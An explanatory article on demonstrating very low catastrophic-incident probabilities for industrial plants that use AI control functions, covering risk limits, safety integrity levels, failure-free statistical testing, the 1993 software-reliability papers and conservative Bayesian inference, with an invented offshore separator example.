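# Demonstrating sufficiently low probabilities of catastrophic incidents in industrial systems that use AI

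## What has to be shown, and how small the numbers are

Offshore platforms, nuclear power stations, chemical works and other large industrial plants can kill many people in one accident. The companies that run them therefore have to show that a catastrophic incident, such as an explosion, a large toxic release or a core melt, is very unlikely, often that it would happen less than once in 10,000 or 100,000 years. Engineers have settled methods for supporting such figures for valves and pressure sensors, and less settled ones for ordinary software. Companies now want to add AI components, which are parts of a system, usually neural networks, whose behaviour comes from training on data. It is unclear how much of the older kind of evidence is still valid for a plant that uses them.

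In December 2024, DNV, a Norwegian company that certifies ships and industrial equipment, told Norway's offshore safety regulator, Havtil, that it is challenging to demonstrate sufficiently low probabilities for incidents with serious or catastrophic consequences. In *“State of the art” for responsible use of artificial intelligence*, Markussen, van der Meulen and colleagues (2024) said this was so even for their example of the table that oil companies use to judge risks, which they called "not particularly strict". The difficulty applies to software of every kind, but they expect that using AI in the functions that run a process will typically make the probabilities even harder to estimate.

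### Risk and the limits on it

A hazard is anything that can do harm. In a gas plant, the main hazard is the pressurized gas. Safety engineers describe each harmful event by its frequency, usually per year, and its severity, such as the number of people it would kill. Risk combines the two, so engineers can compare a rare core melt with a common car crash. A risk matrix is a grid with bands of frequency along one side and bands of severity along the other. Each cell holds a rating, which in DNV's example is high, medium or low. A company will typically treat a high risk as unacceptable and manage a medium one under the ALARP rule, which requires reducing the risk to a level "as low as reasonably practicable".

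At frequencies this low, "once in 100,000 years" means effectively the same as "a 1 in 100,000 chance in any one year". At that frequency, a plant with a working life of thirty years has about a 3 in 10,000 chance of suffering the event before it closes.

Britain's Health and Safety Executive (HSE) classes risks as unacceptable, tolerable or broadly acceptable. HSE's *Reducing Risks, Protecting People* (2001) sets the upper limit of tolerable risk at a 1 in 1,000 chance of death per year for a worker, and 1 in 10,000 for a member of the public who bears the risk in the wider interest of society. For either, a risk below 1 in a million per year is broadly acceptable. For accidents with many victims, HSE proposes that an event killing 50 or more people is intolerable if its estimated frequency is above once in 5,000 years. That figure comes from a study of the installations at Canvey Island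 on the Thames, whose risk to the surrounding population ministers had judged just tolerable after improvements.

*Risk tolerability targets; misconceived, misunderstood and misapplied*, by the risk consultants Stanley, Nicholls and colleagues, describes the HSE document as widely used in industry. But HSE offers its numbers as guidelines, and concedes that the limits on risk to individuals rarely constrain companies, because most industries keep the risk well below them. For example, the annual death rate in British mining and quarrying, including offshore oil and gas, was 1 in 14,564 in 1999/2000.

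Norway leaves more to the companies. According to Markussen and colleagues, Havtil's regulations require each operator to have and use acceptance criteria, but do not fix the limits. The regulations do contain one figure of the same order, in a rule about strength. Under *§ 11 Loads, load effects and resistance*, an accidental load, such as one from a fire or explosion, must not cause the loss of a main safety function if its annual likelihood is 1 in 10,000 or more. A designer can follow that rule without estimating how many people an accident would kill, so it does not replace the operator's own limit.

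The operator presents a safety case, which is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use in a stated setting. The operator bears the burden of proof. Britain's Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR), for example, requires the "duty holder", the operator of the site, to make the case for what it wants to do. If the operator cannot say how often a component fails dangerously, its case is incomplete, and the regulator need not prove the component unsafe. The National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025) explains that a safety case succeeds only if the system operates in environments similar to those its designers considered.

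### Control functions, safety functions and integrity levels

Process plants separate the control function from the safety function. The control function runs the process in normal operation, opening and closing valves to hold a pressure or level where the operator wants it. A separate device with its own sensors performs the safety function, which brings the process to a safe state when a limit is passed, for example by shutting off the inflow when the pressure gets too high. An occasion when the safety function is needed is called a demand.

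A safety function that is rarely needed can be broken for months without anyone noticing. Engineers rate it by its probability of failure on demand (PFD), the chance that it fails when it is needed. The inverse of the PFD is the risk reduction factor, the number by which the function divides the frequency of an accident. Engineers rate a function that works continuously, or that faces frequent demands, by its dangerous failure rate, in failures per hour. The instrument maker Pepperl+Fuchs puts the line between rare and frequent demands at one a year.

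The international standard for electronic safety systems, IEC 61508, groups both measures into four safety integrity levels (SILs). The ranges below come from PR electronics, another instrument maker, which reproduces them from the standards. The risk reduction factors and the figures in years are calculated from those ranges, using 8,760 hours per year.

| Level | PFD (rare demands) | Risk reduction factor | Dangerous failures per hour (continuous or frequent demand) | The hourly rate as years between failures |
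|---|---|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 10⁻² to 10⁻¹ | 10 to 100 | 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ | about 11 to 110 |
| SIL 2 | 10⁻³ to 10⁻² | 100 to 1,000 | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ | about 110 to 1,100 |
| SIL 3 | 10⁻⁴ to 10⁻³ | 1,000 to 10,000 | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ | about 1,100 to 11,000 |
| SIL 4 | 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁴ | 10,000 to 100,000 | 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁸ | about 11,000 to 110,000 |

For hardware, an engineer can calculate where a device falls. PR electronics gives the simplest formula, for a single device whose periodic test finds every hidden fault:

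PFD = λ × T / 2

Here λ is the rate of dangerous faults that stay undetected until the next test, and T is the time between tests. A fault can occur at any time between tests, so on average it stays hidden for half the interval. A shutdown valve with one such fault per million hours and a test once a year has a PFD of 0.000001 × 8,760 / 2, or about 0.0044. This is one failure in roughly 230 demands, which falls within SIL 2. Testing twice a year halves the PFD.

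### How engineers have argued for software

That formula has no term for software. Valves wear, and identical valves fail at different times, so a manufacturer can count the failures and state a rate. A software flaw is present in every copy from the start, or is introduced by a later modification, and has no effect until particular conditions trigger it. The resulting failure is systematic, meaning that it recurs whenever those conditions recur. Calculating its probability requires knowing how many serious flaws the program contains and how likely it is to receive the inputs that trigger them during operation. Markussen and colleagues write that there is no agreed method for calculating either quantity.

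Testing reduces the number of flaws but cannot show that none remain. Inputs can usually arrive in far too many combinations and sequences to test them all, and a program with internal feedback has a practically endless number of paths through it. Years of trouble-free service are some evidence that software is reliable, but it is hard to say how much, because a sequence it has never met may still occur.

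Safety standards deal with this by leaving the probability of software failure out of the calculation for a safety function with a SIL. Instead, they prescribe how developers must analyse risks, write the specification, design, program and test, with stricter rules at each higher SIL. Assessors then assume that the probability of a dangerous software failure is negligible compared with the calculated probability of a random hardware fault. Markussen and colleagues admit that this simplification "can obviously be criticized" and defend it only as the practice across industries in the absence of something better. A SIL 3 certificate therefore rests on a calculation for the hardware and, for the software, on an inspection of the development process rather than a measurement of how often the software fails.

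Development usually follows the V-model. Developers work down one side of the V from requirements to design to code, then up the other side with a test for each stage, so that they catch errors early and can trace every requirement to the part that fulfils it. The car industry's standard, ISO 26262, has the same basis. According to *Machine Learning in Certified Systems* (Delseny, Gabreau and colleagues, 2021), the standard treats software failures as systematic and hardware failures as either systematic or random, and for software it relies on traceable requirements and several levels of tests. British nuclear practice adds a further requirement. After the developer has shown excellence at every stage of production, an independent party must examine the finished system.

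In the petroleum industry, these strict rules cover only the independent barriers, so they do not apply to most control software. Suppliers of a control function are largely free to choose their own hardware, operating system and development methods, but they can claim very little reliability for it. If the function controls a safety-critical process and has no SIL or equivalent, the standards require the assumption that a dangerous undetected fault will occur more often than once in ten years. That rate is close to the weak end of SIL 1, the lowest level in the table above, so a supplier who has not followed the prescribed practices cannot claim even SIL 1. The lighter rules may also make it easier to bring AI into control functions than into safety functions. DNV expects AI to appear first in documents, program code and advisory tools, and in control functions in the longer term. It thinks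 safety systems in the sector are unlikely to contain AI in the short term, because the burden of proof is so heavy and their logic is simple enough to do without it.

### Why a trained model does not fit that practice

Prescribed development works because people decide what the software should do, write it down, then build and check the software against what they wrote. Delseny and colleagues, engineers and researchers from aviation, rail and the car industry, say that a trained model differs from classical software because data, rather than instructions, determine its behaviour. Adelard's *Characterisation of safety of AI technologies and AI framework* (2026), a study that the British safety consultancy made for ONR, gives the fullest account of what this means for a high-hazard industry.

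Developers tend to use AI for tasks where they cannot state the right output for every input, such as recognising a person in an image or solving a complex optimisation problem. Adelard observes that if they could state it, they could probably program the function without AI. Instead, they give a general requirement and a large set of examples. The examples become the real specification, which may differ from what the designer intended, so a tester lacks a full definition of failure. This is less of a problem for some industrial tasks than for images. Everyone agrees that a vessel must not exceed its design pressure, and a tester can check that. But nobody has written down the correct valve position for each of the states that lead up to exceeding it.

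Reviewers also cannot trace requirements through a neural network as they can through a conventional program, where they follow each requirement into the design and then to the lines of code that carry it out. A neural network's behaviour depends on numerical parameters, millions or billions of them in the large models that the National Academies discuss. No reviewer can inspect these to find errors or gaps in what the training covered, and it is unclear what a reviewer would look for. Delseny and colleagues list three sources of error in learning itself: the chosen type of model may be unable to represent the right function, the training data are only a sample of what can occur, and the optimisation may stop short of the best available solution. Even a competent team that follows every rule will have all three. For this reason, Adelard doubts whether the word "fault" applies to a trained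 model.

Testing also provides less evidence about an AI model than about a conventional controller. If a simple controller that opens a valve in proportion to excess pressure behaves correctly at 70 bar and at 72 bar, an engineer can infer what it does at 71. Adelard warns that an AI model's output is often a poorly behaved function of its inputs, with edge cases and artefacts between the test points, so this inference fails. The consultancy is mainly concerned with images and video, where the range of possible inputs is enormous. A network that reads ten sensors has fewer possible inputs, but still too many to test them all. With 100 distinguishable values per sensor, there are 10²⁰ combinations, before counting the order in which they arrive.

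The last difficulty is that neural networks are hard to repair. A programmer can fix a bug by changing a few lines, testing the change and rerunning a limited set of older tests, but a developer who finds a bad output from a network has to alter the data or the model and train again. The new network may behave differently on every input, including those the old one handled well. Nobody can yet predict the effect of such a change except in the simplest models, so all testing has to start over. Adelard considers the change likely to introduce new errors. Developers therefore mostly lose the usual benefit of a disciplined process, in which each stage removes mistakes made in the one before. Good practice for training is also unsettled, and any list of approved methods may soon be out of date.

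The National Academies compare the 5 per cent error rate that counts as excellent on ImageNet, a standard test of image recognition, with the failure rates below 10⁻⁹ that current practice for critical software supports. The comparison is rough, because the first figure is wrong labels per image and the second is dangerous failures per hour, and a wrong label need not be dangerous. Performance on photographs is also weak evidence of how well a network would read pressure gauges. But even if the comparison is wrong by a factor of a thousand, a gap of several orders of magnitude remains, and the National Academies consider it essentially impossible to close by statistical learning alone.

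Markussen and colleagues at DNV argue that problems caused by AI will often be a special case of problems caused by software, and that existing strategies will remain relevant. Adelard, by contrast, thinks that in many cases no amount of testing is likely to raise confidence in an AI component to the level expected of conventional software. The two positions are compatible. DNV is considering plants designed on the assumption that the control function will sometimes fail, with an independent device to catch the failure. In such a plant, it matters little whether a programmer or a training run produced the bad command, provided that the device can detect the result. Adelard's objection applies fully where there is no such device, or where the device detects too little, and the safety case has to include a figure for the AI component itself.

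Getting that figure is the open problem. Adelard accepts that a trained model's failures are in principle systematic, because a fixed network makes the same mistake whenever it receives the same input. But nobody can list the inputs that cause the mistakes, so Adelard finds it more practical to treat the failures as random. The assessor then has to estimate the frequency of dangerous failures, which the safety standards allowed engineers not to calculate. That frequency depends on the network's operational profile, the probability distribution of the conditions and inputs it meets in use.

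### The example plant

The example throughout is an invented offshore platform, where a mixture of gas and liquid from the wells flows into a separator, a steel pressure vessel in which the liquid sinks and the gas leaves at the top. A neural network reads the sensors on and around the vessel and sets the pressure and the flow. The company trained it before installation, and it does not learn while it runs. If the network lets the pressure rise too far and nothing else intervenes, the vessel can rupture, and the escaping gas can ignite and kill the crew.

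The company's limit for a rupture with deaths is 1 in 100,000 per year. This is twenty times stricter than HSE's line of 1 in 5,000 for accidents with 50 or more deaths. It should be stricter, because many kinds of accident can kill a platform's crew, and twenty separate events at the company's limit would together reach HSE's line. For a crew member who spends half the year aboard and would die in any such rupture, the limit allows a risk of 1 in 200,000 a year from this event. That is far below HSE's ceiling of 1 in 1,000 for workers, but five times the level HSE regards as broadly acceptable.

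The limit is equivalent to about 1.1 × 10⁻⁹ per hour. If every dangerous failure of the network led straight to a deadly rupture, the network would have to perform near the most demanding end of SIL 4. Because the network is a control function without a SIL, the company has to assume that it fails dangerously more than once in ten years. That rate is at least 10,000 times the limit, and the company has to account for the whole difference through independent protective layers or evidence about the network itself.

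## How much failure-free testing a small probability requires

The most direct way to estimate how often the network fails is to test it many times under realistic conditions and count the failures. If it never fails, a short calculation turns the number of tests into an upper limit on the probability of failure. The calculation is the same for a valve, a conventional program or a neural network.

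### From passed tests to an upper bound

Take a safety function with an unknown PFD, p. It passes one test with probability 1 − p. If the tests are independent, it passes n of them in a row with probability

(1 − p)ⁿ

A function with a PFD of 1 in 100 would pass 100 tests in a row 37% of the time, so 100 passes are weak evidence of anything better. It would pass 300 in a row only about 5% of the time. After 300 passes, then, either the PFD is below 1 in 100 or the tester has had luck of a kind that comes at most once in twenty campaigns. Statisticians call 1 in 100 the 95% upper bound. To find it for any number of tests, set (1 − p)ⁿ equal to 0.05 and solve for p:

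upper bound = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

The 3 appears because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. For 99% confidence, 0.01 replaces 0.05 and the bound becomes about 4.6/n. After 30,000 passes, the PFD is below 1 in 10,000 with 95% confidence, or below about 1 in 6,500 with 99%. The 95% means that a system with a PFD of 1 in 10,000 or more would pass all 30,000 tests at most 5% of the time. It is not the probability that this particular system's PFD is below 1 in 10,000, which also depends on what the assessor believed before the tests.

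If one test fails, the engineer has to count the ways of getting one failure as well as none, and solves

(1 − p)ⁿ + n p (1 − p)ⁿ⁻¹ = 0.05

One failure raises the bound to about 4.74/n. With 30,000 tests, that is an increase from 1.0 to 1.6 in 10,000, and a campaign that allows for one failure needs about 47,400 tests to support 1 in 10,000. The tester has to choose that allowance before starting. If she plans 30,000 tests and extends the campaign only after seeing a failure, a function exactly at the limit has two chances to pass, and it passes 7.6% of the time instead of 5%.

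Developers also run the risk that a system meets the requirement but fails the test. A function that only just meets a limit of 1 failure in 10,000 has a 95% chance of failing at least once in 30,000 tests. Even a function with a tenth of that failure probability has a 26% chance. In practice, failure-free testing can support a claim only if the system's actual failure probability is much lower than the claimed one.

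### Tests and hours for each integrity level

For a function that works continuously, testing is measured in hours instead of the number of tests. If the dangerous failure rate λ is constant, the probability of running for t hours without a dangerous failure is e^(−λt), and after t such hours the 95% upper bound on λ is about 3/t. The table gives the amount of failure-free testing needed to reach the strict end of each SIL band.

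| Level | PFD to show | Failure-free demands, 95% | Failure-free demands, 99% | Hourly rate to show | Failure-free hours, 95% | In years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 10⁻² | 300 | 460 | 10⁻⁶ | 3 million | 340 |
| SIL 2 | 10⁻³ | 3,000 | 4,600 | 10⁻⁷ | 30 million | 3,400 |
| SIL 3 | 10⁻⁴ | 30,000 | 46,000 | 10⁻⁸ | 300 million | 34,000 |
| SIL 4 | 10⁻⁵ | 300,000 | 460,000 | 10⁻⁹ | 3 billion | 340,000 |

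Showing only that a function meets the weak end of a band takes a tenth as much failure-free testing. An advisory annex to IEC 61508 on pre-existing software gives nearly the same figures, also based on the strict ends of the bands. Daniels and Tudor (2022) reproduce these figures in *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*. Ladkin and Littlewood (2015) found the annex's guidance sparse and sometimes misleading, and set out to replace it in *Practical Statistical Evaluation of Critical Software*.

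The example platform's limit is one deadly rupture in 100,000 years. If the network had to meet that limit alone, the company would need about 300,000 plant-years without a dangerous failure, which would take a hundred identical platforms 3,000 years. The company could realistically collect thirty failure-free plant-years, which would show with 95% confidence that the network fails dangerously less than once in ten years. That is roughly the lowest rate the company may claim for a control function without a SIL, and it is still 10,000 times the limit.

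### Why a program's failures can count as random

A fixed program or network repeats its mistake whenever the same conditions recur. Its failures are random because nobody can predict exactly which inputs the plant's wells, weather and crew will produce, or when. *How Often Does Your Program Fail?* (Ray and Thakkar, 2026) defines a deterministic program's failure rate as the sum of the probabilities, in use, of all the inputs on which it goes wrong.

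Suppose the platform's network estimates the pressure wrongly whenever a large slug of liquid arrives while one particular sensor is drifting, and at no other time. If this combination occurs once in 500 years, the network's dangerous failure rate is once in 500 years. The same network would have a higher rate on a platform with more slugs, so a failure rate is meaningful only for a network operating in particular conditions.

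Daniels and Tudor, who work for two British software companies, reject the whole approach, mainly because it assumes the same probability of failure every time the program runs. They describe a program that works 65,535 times and then fails on the next run because a counter overflows. Another program mishandles 29 February. If it had started on 1 March 2016, it would have run for 35,040 hours without trouble and then failed on 29 February 2020.

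In *Evaluating Software Execution as a Bernoulli Process*, Ladkin (2022) replied that such examples break the conditions the statistical model requires, and so cannot refute it. The leap-day program supports him, because four years of consecutive days are not a random sample of dates. A tester who picked dates at random from the four-year cycle would pick 29 February once in 1,461 tests on average, and about 4,400 tests would expose the fault with 95% probability. But only a tester who has thought of varying the date can do this. Nothing in the 35,040 failure-free hours indicates that a condition has gone untested, so Daniels and Tudor are right that a long record can mislead someone who does not know what the program depends on.

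### What the calculation assumes

The bound of 3/n holds only under four conditions.

- The tester draws the inputs from the operational profile. If the tests leave out conditions that make up a fraction w of real demands, the function might fail on all of them, and a cautious engineer has to add w to the bound. A campaign that omits one demand in a thousand cannot support a PFD below 1 in 1,000, however many tests it contains.
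- The tests are independent. Salako and Zhao (2022), in *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests*, think this makes sense for some systems, such as a function that rarely faces a demand and whose state and surroundings reset in between. Elsewhere failures can cluster, because conditions that a system handles badly may persist for a while. Two sets of readings taken from a separator one second apart are close to being the same test.
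- Someone or something reliably tells right outputs from wrong ones. Software engineers call this judge the test oracle. If it overlooks half of all failures at random, the true bound is twice as high as the calculated one. If it overlooks one kind of failure every time, the tests put no limit on that kind at all.
- The system does not change. Daniels and Tudor point out that 10,000 hours without a failure are much better evidence than 10,000 hours in which developers found and fixed ten faults, although no known fault remains in either case. After any change to the program or the hardware it runs on, the count starts again, unless the developer can justify keeping the earlier results. For a neural network, retraining is such a change.

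The third condition is relatively easy to meet on the platform, where exceeding the vessel's design pressure counts as a failure. The second is harder to meet. The network runs continuously, so its hours of operation contain far fewer independent situations than readings.

### The two papers of 1993

Two papers published in 1993 used this arithmetic to make a general argument about software. Both were written with aircraft in mind. The usual requirement for aircraft was fewer than 10⁻⁹ catastrophic failure conditions per hour, almost the same as the platform's limit of 1.1 × 10⁻⁹.

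Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, start from the premise that anyone who quantifies other risks must also quantify the risk from software. If a safety analysis needs a figure for a computer, someone has to demonstrate that figure. They then ask what could demonstrate it before the computer enters service.

For testing, they treat the failure rate λ as unknown and begin with a flat prior, which gives every possible value of λ the same weight. After t₀ hours without failure, the updated distribution of λ is t₀e^(−λt₀). Averaging the chance of surviving another t hours over that distribution gives

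∫ e^(−λt) · t₀e^(−λt₀) dλ = t₀ / (t₀ + t)

with the integral running over all positive λ. When t equals t₀, the answer is one half. A network that has run for thirty years without a dangerous failure has an even chance of managing thirty more. An assessor who wants an even chance of 10⁹ failure-free hours has to watch 10⁹ of them first. On the same formula, the platform would need about 100,000 failure-free years before the chance of a dangerous failure in the next year fell to 1 in 100,000. The earlier calculation gave 300,000, because it asked for 95% confidence. As Littlewood and Strigini say, the two approaches generally agree to within a factor of ten unless the assessor brings very strong prior beliefs.

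They admit that a flat prior is "rather unrealistic", so they try the calculation with an assessor who has prior beliefs. This assessor wants to conclude, after 1,000 failure-free hours, that the system has an even chance of surviving a million hours. In one of their examples where this works, the assessor must already have put the chance at 46% before the test, so the test added only four percentage points.

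Littlewood and Strigini examine the possible sources of that confidence. One is debugging, which has diminishing returns. In the records of one command and control system, total testing time grew almost twelvefold between the 40th failure and the 130th, while the estimated mean time to the next failure grew less than fourfold. The faults that cause failures most often tend to show up first, so each later fault takes longer to find and removing it improves the program less. A bad repair can also make the program worse, by an amount nobody can bound in advance.

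A development method's past success is only limited evidence that its next product will meet its target. If the method has succeeded n times out of n and the assessor knows nothing else, the probability that it succeeds next time is (n + 1)/(n + 2). After ten successes, there is still a 1 in 12 chance that the next product misses its target. This calculation assumes that somebody has established that the earlier products met their targets. Littlewood and Strigini judge that adding such evidence to a long failure-free test strengthens the claim, but not dramatically. They conclude that a developer might build a system that meets a target of 10⁻⁹, but nobody would know until it had been in use for a very long time.

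Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, reached a blunter conclusion from a similar starting point. The two NASA researchers assume a constant probability of failure per input and a requirement of 10⁻⁹ for a ten-hour mission, which means an average of 10¹⁰ hours between failures. They calculate how long a tester would expect to wait for the first failure:

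| Copies on test | Expected wait for the first failure |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1,141,550 years |
| 10 | 114,155 years |
| 100 | 11,415 years |
| 10,000 | 114 years |

One failure is not enough to distinguish such a system from one that is ten times worse. Limiting the risk of rejecting the good system to 5% and the risk of accepting the bad one to 1% requires waiting for three failures, which takes 342 years with 10,000 copies.

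Butler and Finelli also examined two ways around the problem. One was to extrapolate the trend of improvement seen during debugging. They fitted such trends to six experimental programs and calculated how long it would take to find the last fault that had to be removed. The estimates ranged from 45,000 to 680,000 years, even on the generous assumption that the trend would continue unchanged.

The other was to have separate teams write several versions of a program and let the versions vote. If three versions each fail once in a million executions, and do so independently, two or more fail together only about three times in a trillion. But independence is itself a claim about very rare events. Suppose each version fails once in 10⁵ hours and two of them fail together once in 10⁷. Designers who assumed independence would expect a joint failure only once in roughly 10¹⁰ hours, and a hundred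 years of testing would probably show no joint failure to correct them. Butler and Finelli also cite an experiment by Knight and Leveson, who ran 27 versions of one program on a million inputs and found that versions failed together much more often than independence predicts.

Butler and Finelli therefore see a choice between relaxing the requirement and giving up on measuring it. Littlewood and Strigini prefer to design the plant so that nobody needs to demonstrate such a low failure probability for the software. They cite British nuclear guidance of the time, under which safety-critical software was never assumed to have a PFD better than 1 in 10,000, so separate safety mechanisms were necessary. In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (2011), they reject the common reading of their earlier paper as setting a limit at about that level. The failure probability anyone can claim depends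 on the system, the available evidence and how much testing somebody will pay for.

Neither argument depends on how the developer produced the software, so both apply unchanged to a trained network. *Safe AI vs Safe use of AI* (Winther and Fredriksen, 2025) cites the 1993 papers when it says that assurance for AI in safety-critical systems cannot rest on testing alone. That is true for a limit like the platform's but not as a general rule, since 300 good tests without a failure are enough for a PFD of 1 in 100.

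### Running many copies at once

Operating hours on different copies of a system can be added together, so 10,000 platforms with the same network would collect 300,000 plant-years in thirty years. This does not help a company that needs the evidence before it installs the first network. It also assumes that the copies meet independent conditions. Ten platforms in one oil field go through the same storm on the same day, and for that day they may amount to little more than one test.

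Short runs provide even weaker evidence. Daniels and Tudor compare a million copies running for one hour each with one copy running for a million hours. The formula gives the same result for both, but the first experiment gives no assurance about the second hour of operation. On the platform, sensors drift and sand collects in the bottom of the separator over months. One-hour runs that start with a clean vessel would not reveal a fault that appears only after such a build-up, no matter how many were done.

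Failure-free testing is much more practical for a function that acts rarely and starts afresh each time, because it can be tested in many short runs. If a test of a shutdown function takes one minute, a single test rig can run 30,000 of them in three weeks. *Software, the Urn Model, and Failure* reports that statistical methods have been used successfully to assess the software of protection systems in British nuclear plants. Butler and Finelli's million-year wait applies to a system that receives ten inputs a second. If it received one a day and each test still took a tenth of a second, the wait would shrink to 1.3 years. They warn, however, that slow systems usually need longer for each input, and that checking an answer often takes longer than producing it. The network on the platform is poorly suited to this kind of testing, because it adjusts valves continuously and its situation depends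 on its earlier actions.

The company could also run the copies on computers, against a simulated separator. A thousand machines, each running a thousand times faster than real time, would simulate 300,000 plant-years in about 110 days. In their 2011 review, Littlewood and Strigini accept that cheap computing has made very extensive simulated testing feasible. The remaining doubt is whether the test equipment and the oracle are completely trustworthy. The simulated years count as evidence only if the conditions that the simulator omits or gets wrong would cause less than one dangerous failure in 100,000 real years, and running the simulator for longer cannot establish that.

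## Adding prior knowledge with conservative Bayesian inference

By the time tests begin, an assessor has usually seen the system's design and the results of earlier checks, and perhaps the service records of similar products. The bound of 3/n does not include this evidence. If she could include it, she might need fewer tests, which matters for a network that would otherwise need 300,000 failure-free plant-years.

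Bayes' theorem is the standard way to take prior knowledge into account. The assessor starts with a prior distribution, which gives each possible PFD a weight according to how likely she considered it before the tests. She then multiplies each weight by the probability that a function with that PFD would have produced the test results, and rescales the weights so that they add up to one. This gives the posterior distribution. Its average, the expected PFD, is the probability that the function fails on the next demand.

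### Why an ordinary prior claims too much

Few people can justify how likely they think every possible PFD between 0 and 1 is. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (Zhao, Salako and colleagues, 2020) observes that assessors therefore tend to choose a distribution that looks plausible or makes the mathematics easy, which adds assumptions that no evidence supports. These assumptions do little harm when there are plenty of failures to learn from, but the conclusion depends heavily on them when there are few or none.

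Three priors from Salako and Zhao (2022), in *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments*, show how much the choice of prior matters. All are from the Beta family, which is commonly used in practice, and have an expected PFD of 1 in 10,000. Their shapes differ, and the probability of a PFD below 1 in 10,000 is 60%, 63% and 83% respectively. After 10,000 failure-free demands, the expected PFD is 1 in 15,000, 1 in 20,000 and 1 in 110,000. An assessor who knew only the average would have no reason to prefer one of these shapes, but the choice would change the result by a factor of up to about seven.

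Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues introduced conservative Bayesian inference in 2011 to avoid this. The assessor states only the few beliefs she can defend, for example that she is 90% sure the PFD is below 1 in 10,000. Infinitely many priors are consistent with that belief. Each gives a posterior when combined with the test results, and she reports the worst one. Anyone who argues for a worse figure has to dispute her stated beliefs, the test results or the statistical model.

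*Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* (Salako and Muhammad, 2025) shows how to simplify the search when the beliefs are probabilities that the PFD lies in each of a few ranges. The assessor need only consider priors that put all the probability of each range at a single point, and then find the worst point in each range.

### The worst case before any tests

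Suppose the assessor believes that the PFD is at most p, and her doubt about this is x. She has not said how good the function is if she is right, or how bad it is if she is wrong. In the worst case, the PFD is exactly p if she is right, and the function fails on every demand if she is wrong. The expected PFD is then

(1 − x) × p + x × 1 = x + p − xp

With 1% doubt about a claim of 1 in 1,000, this is 0.01 + 0.001 − 0.00001 = 0.01099, or about 1 in 91. The doubt contributes ten times as much as the claim. Claiming a lower PFD helps little, because with 1% doubt the result can never be better than 1 in 100. To reach an expected PFD of 1 in 1,000 without tests, the assessor could claim 1 in 10,000, but she would have to be 99.91% sure of it.

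### Adding failure-free demands

Suppose an assessor is 90% sure that a function contains no fault that could ever make it fail. Researchers call this figure the probability of perfection. It can be reasonable to estimate it for a very simple program, such as one that compares a few readings with fixed limits. Even a short test campaign then improves the result a great deal, because a function that fails every time would fail its first test.

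The function now handles 1,000 demands without a failure. A perfect function would do so with certainty. If it is imperfect and has a PFD of q, it would do so with probability (1 − q)¹⁰⁰⁰. The expected PFD after the tests is therefore

0.1 × q × (1 − q)¹⁰⁰⁰ / [0.9 + 0.1 × (1 − q)¹⁰⁰⁰]

The assessor has no opinion about q, so she looks for the value that makes this largest.

| PFD if the function is imperfect | Chance of passing 1,000 demands | Doubt remaining after the tests | Expected PFD |
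|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 0.004% | 0.0005% | 1 in 21 million |
| 1 in 960 | 35% | 3.8% | 1 in 25,000 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 90% | 9.1% | 1 in 110,000 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 99% | 9.9% | 1 in 1 million |

A bad function would almost certainly have failed during the tests, and a very good one will do little harm later. The worst case lies between them, at a PFD of about 1 in 960, and gives an expected PFD of 3.9 in 100,000. Before the tests, the same beliefs allowed an expected PFD as high as 1 in 10.

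A flat prior gives an expected PFD of about 1 in 1,000 after the same tests, which is 25 times higher. The result is sensitive to how confident the assessor is that the system is perfect. If she can justify only 50% confidence, the worst expected PFD is 28 in 100,000, and if she can justify 99%, it is 0.37 in 100,000. When the doubt x is small, the worst expected PFD after n failure-free demands is roughly 0.37x/n.

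The gain is smaller if she wants an upper bound instead of an average. To be 95% sure that the PFD is below some limit p, she has to consider the case where all her doubt sits just above p. She then needs

0.9 / [0.9 + 0.1 × (1 − p)ⁿ] = 0.95

which requires (1 − p)ⁿ to fall to 0.47. Testing alone requires it to fall to 0.05. The bound is about 0.75/n instead of 3/n, so a 90% belief in perfection saves three quarters of the tests. (The two kinds of 95% have different meanings, but people use both to make the same decisions.)

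Zhao and colleagues did this calculation for self-driving cars. Human drivers in the United States had 1.09 fatal events per 100 million miles in 2013. With the ordinary method, which uses no prior, it takes 275 million miles without a fatality to show with 95% confidence that a car is no worse. An assessor who is already 90% sure that the car is a hundred times safer than a human driver needs 69 million. One who is only 10% sure needs 476 million, more than with no prior, because the calculation puts most of her belief just above the limit. Neither assessor can claim that the car is more than a hundred times safer, because neither has stated a belief about anything safer than that.

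Prior belief that a system is perfect also changes long-term forecasts. Strigini and Povyakalo derived the worst case for a possibly perfect system in 2013, and Salako and Muhammad restate their result. With a 90% prior probability of perfection, a system that has run for thirty years without a dangerous failure has at least a 97% chance of running for thirty more without one. A flat prior gives a 50% chance. With the 90% prior, the chance never falls below 90%, however long the forecast period.

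As the table shows, the worst prior for one question need not be the worst for another. If the assessor kept the value of 1 in 960 and asked how sure she can be that the PFD is no more than 1 in 10,000, she would answer 96%. The true worst case puts the doubt just above 1 in 10,000 and leaves her only 91% sure. Zhao and colleagues warn that such mistakes are always optimistic. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (Salako and Muhammad, 2026) finds that claims can also be dangerously optimistic when they are based on logs that record a failure but not whether it was a false alarm or a missed hazard, even if the assessor tries to use the logs cautiously.

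### What one failure does

A single failure proves that the function is not perfect, which rules out the possibility to which the assessor gave 90% probability. She said nothing about the other 10%, and the worst case there is a function that fails almost every time. Further successes do not change this worst case. A thousand of them would be extremely unlikely with such a function, but she has offered no other explanation for the failure. Salako and Muhammad defend this result, arguing that the method can only be as pessimistic as the stated beliefs and the observations allow. In practice, an assessor who expects any failures has to state more of her beliefs at the start. If she states probabilities for ranges of PFD, she needs at least three ranges, and evidence that the function is very reliable but not perfect.

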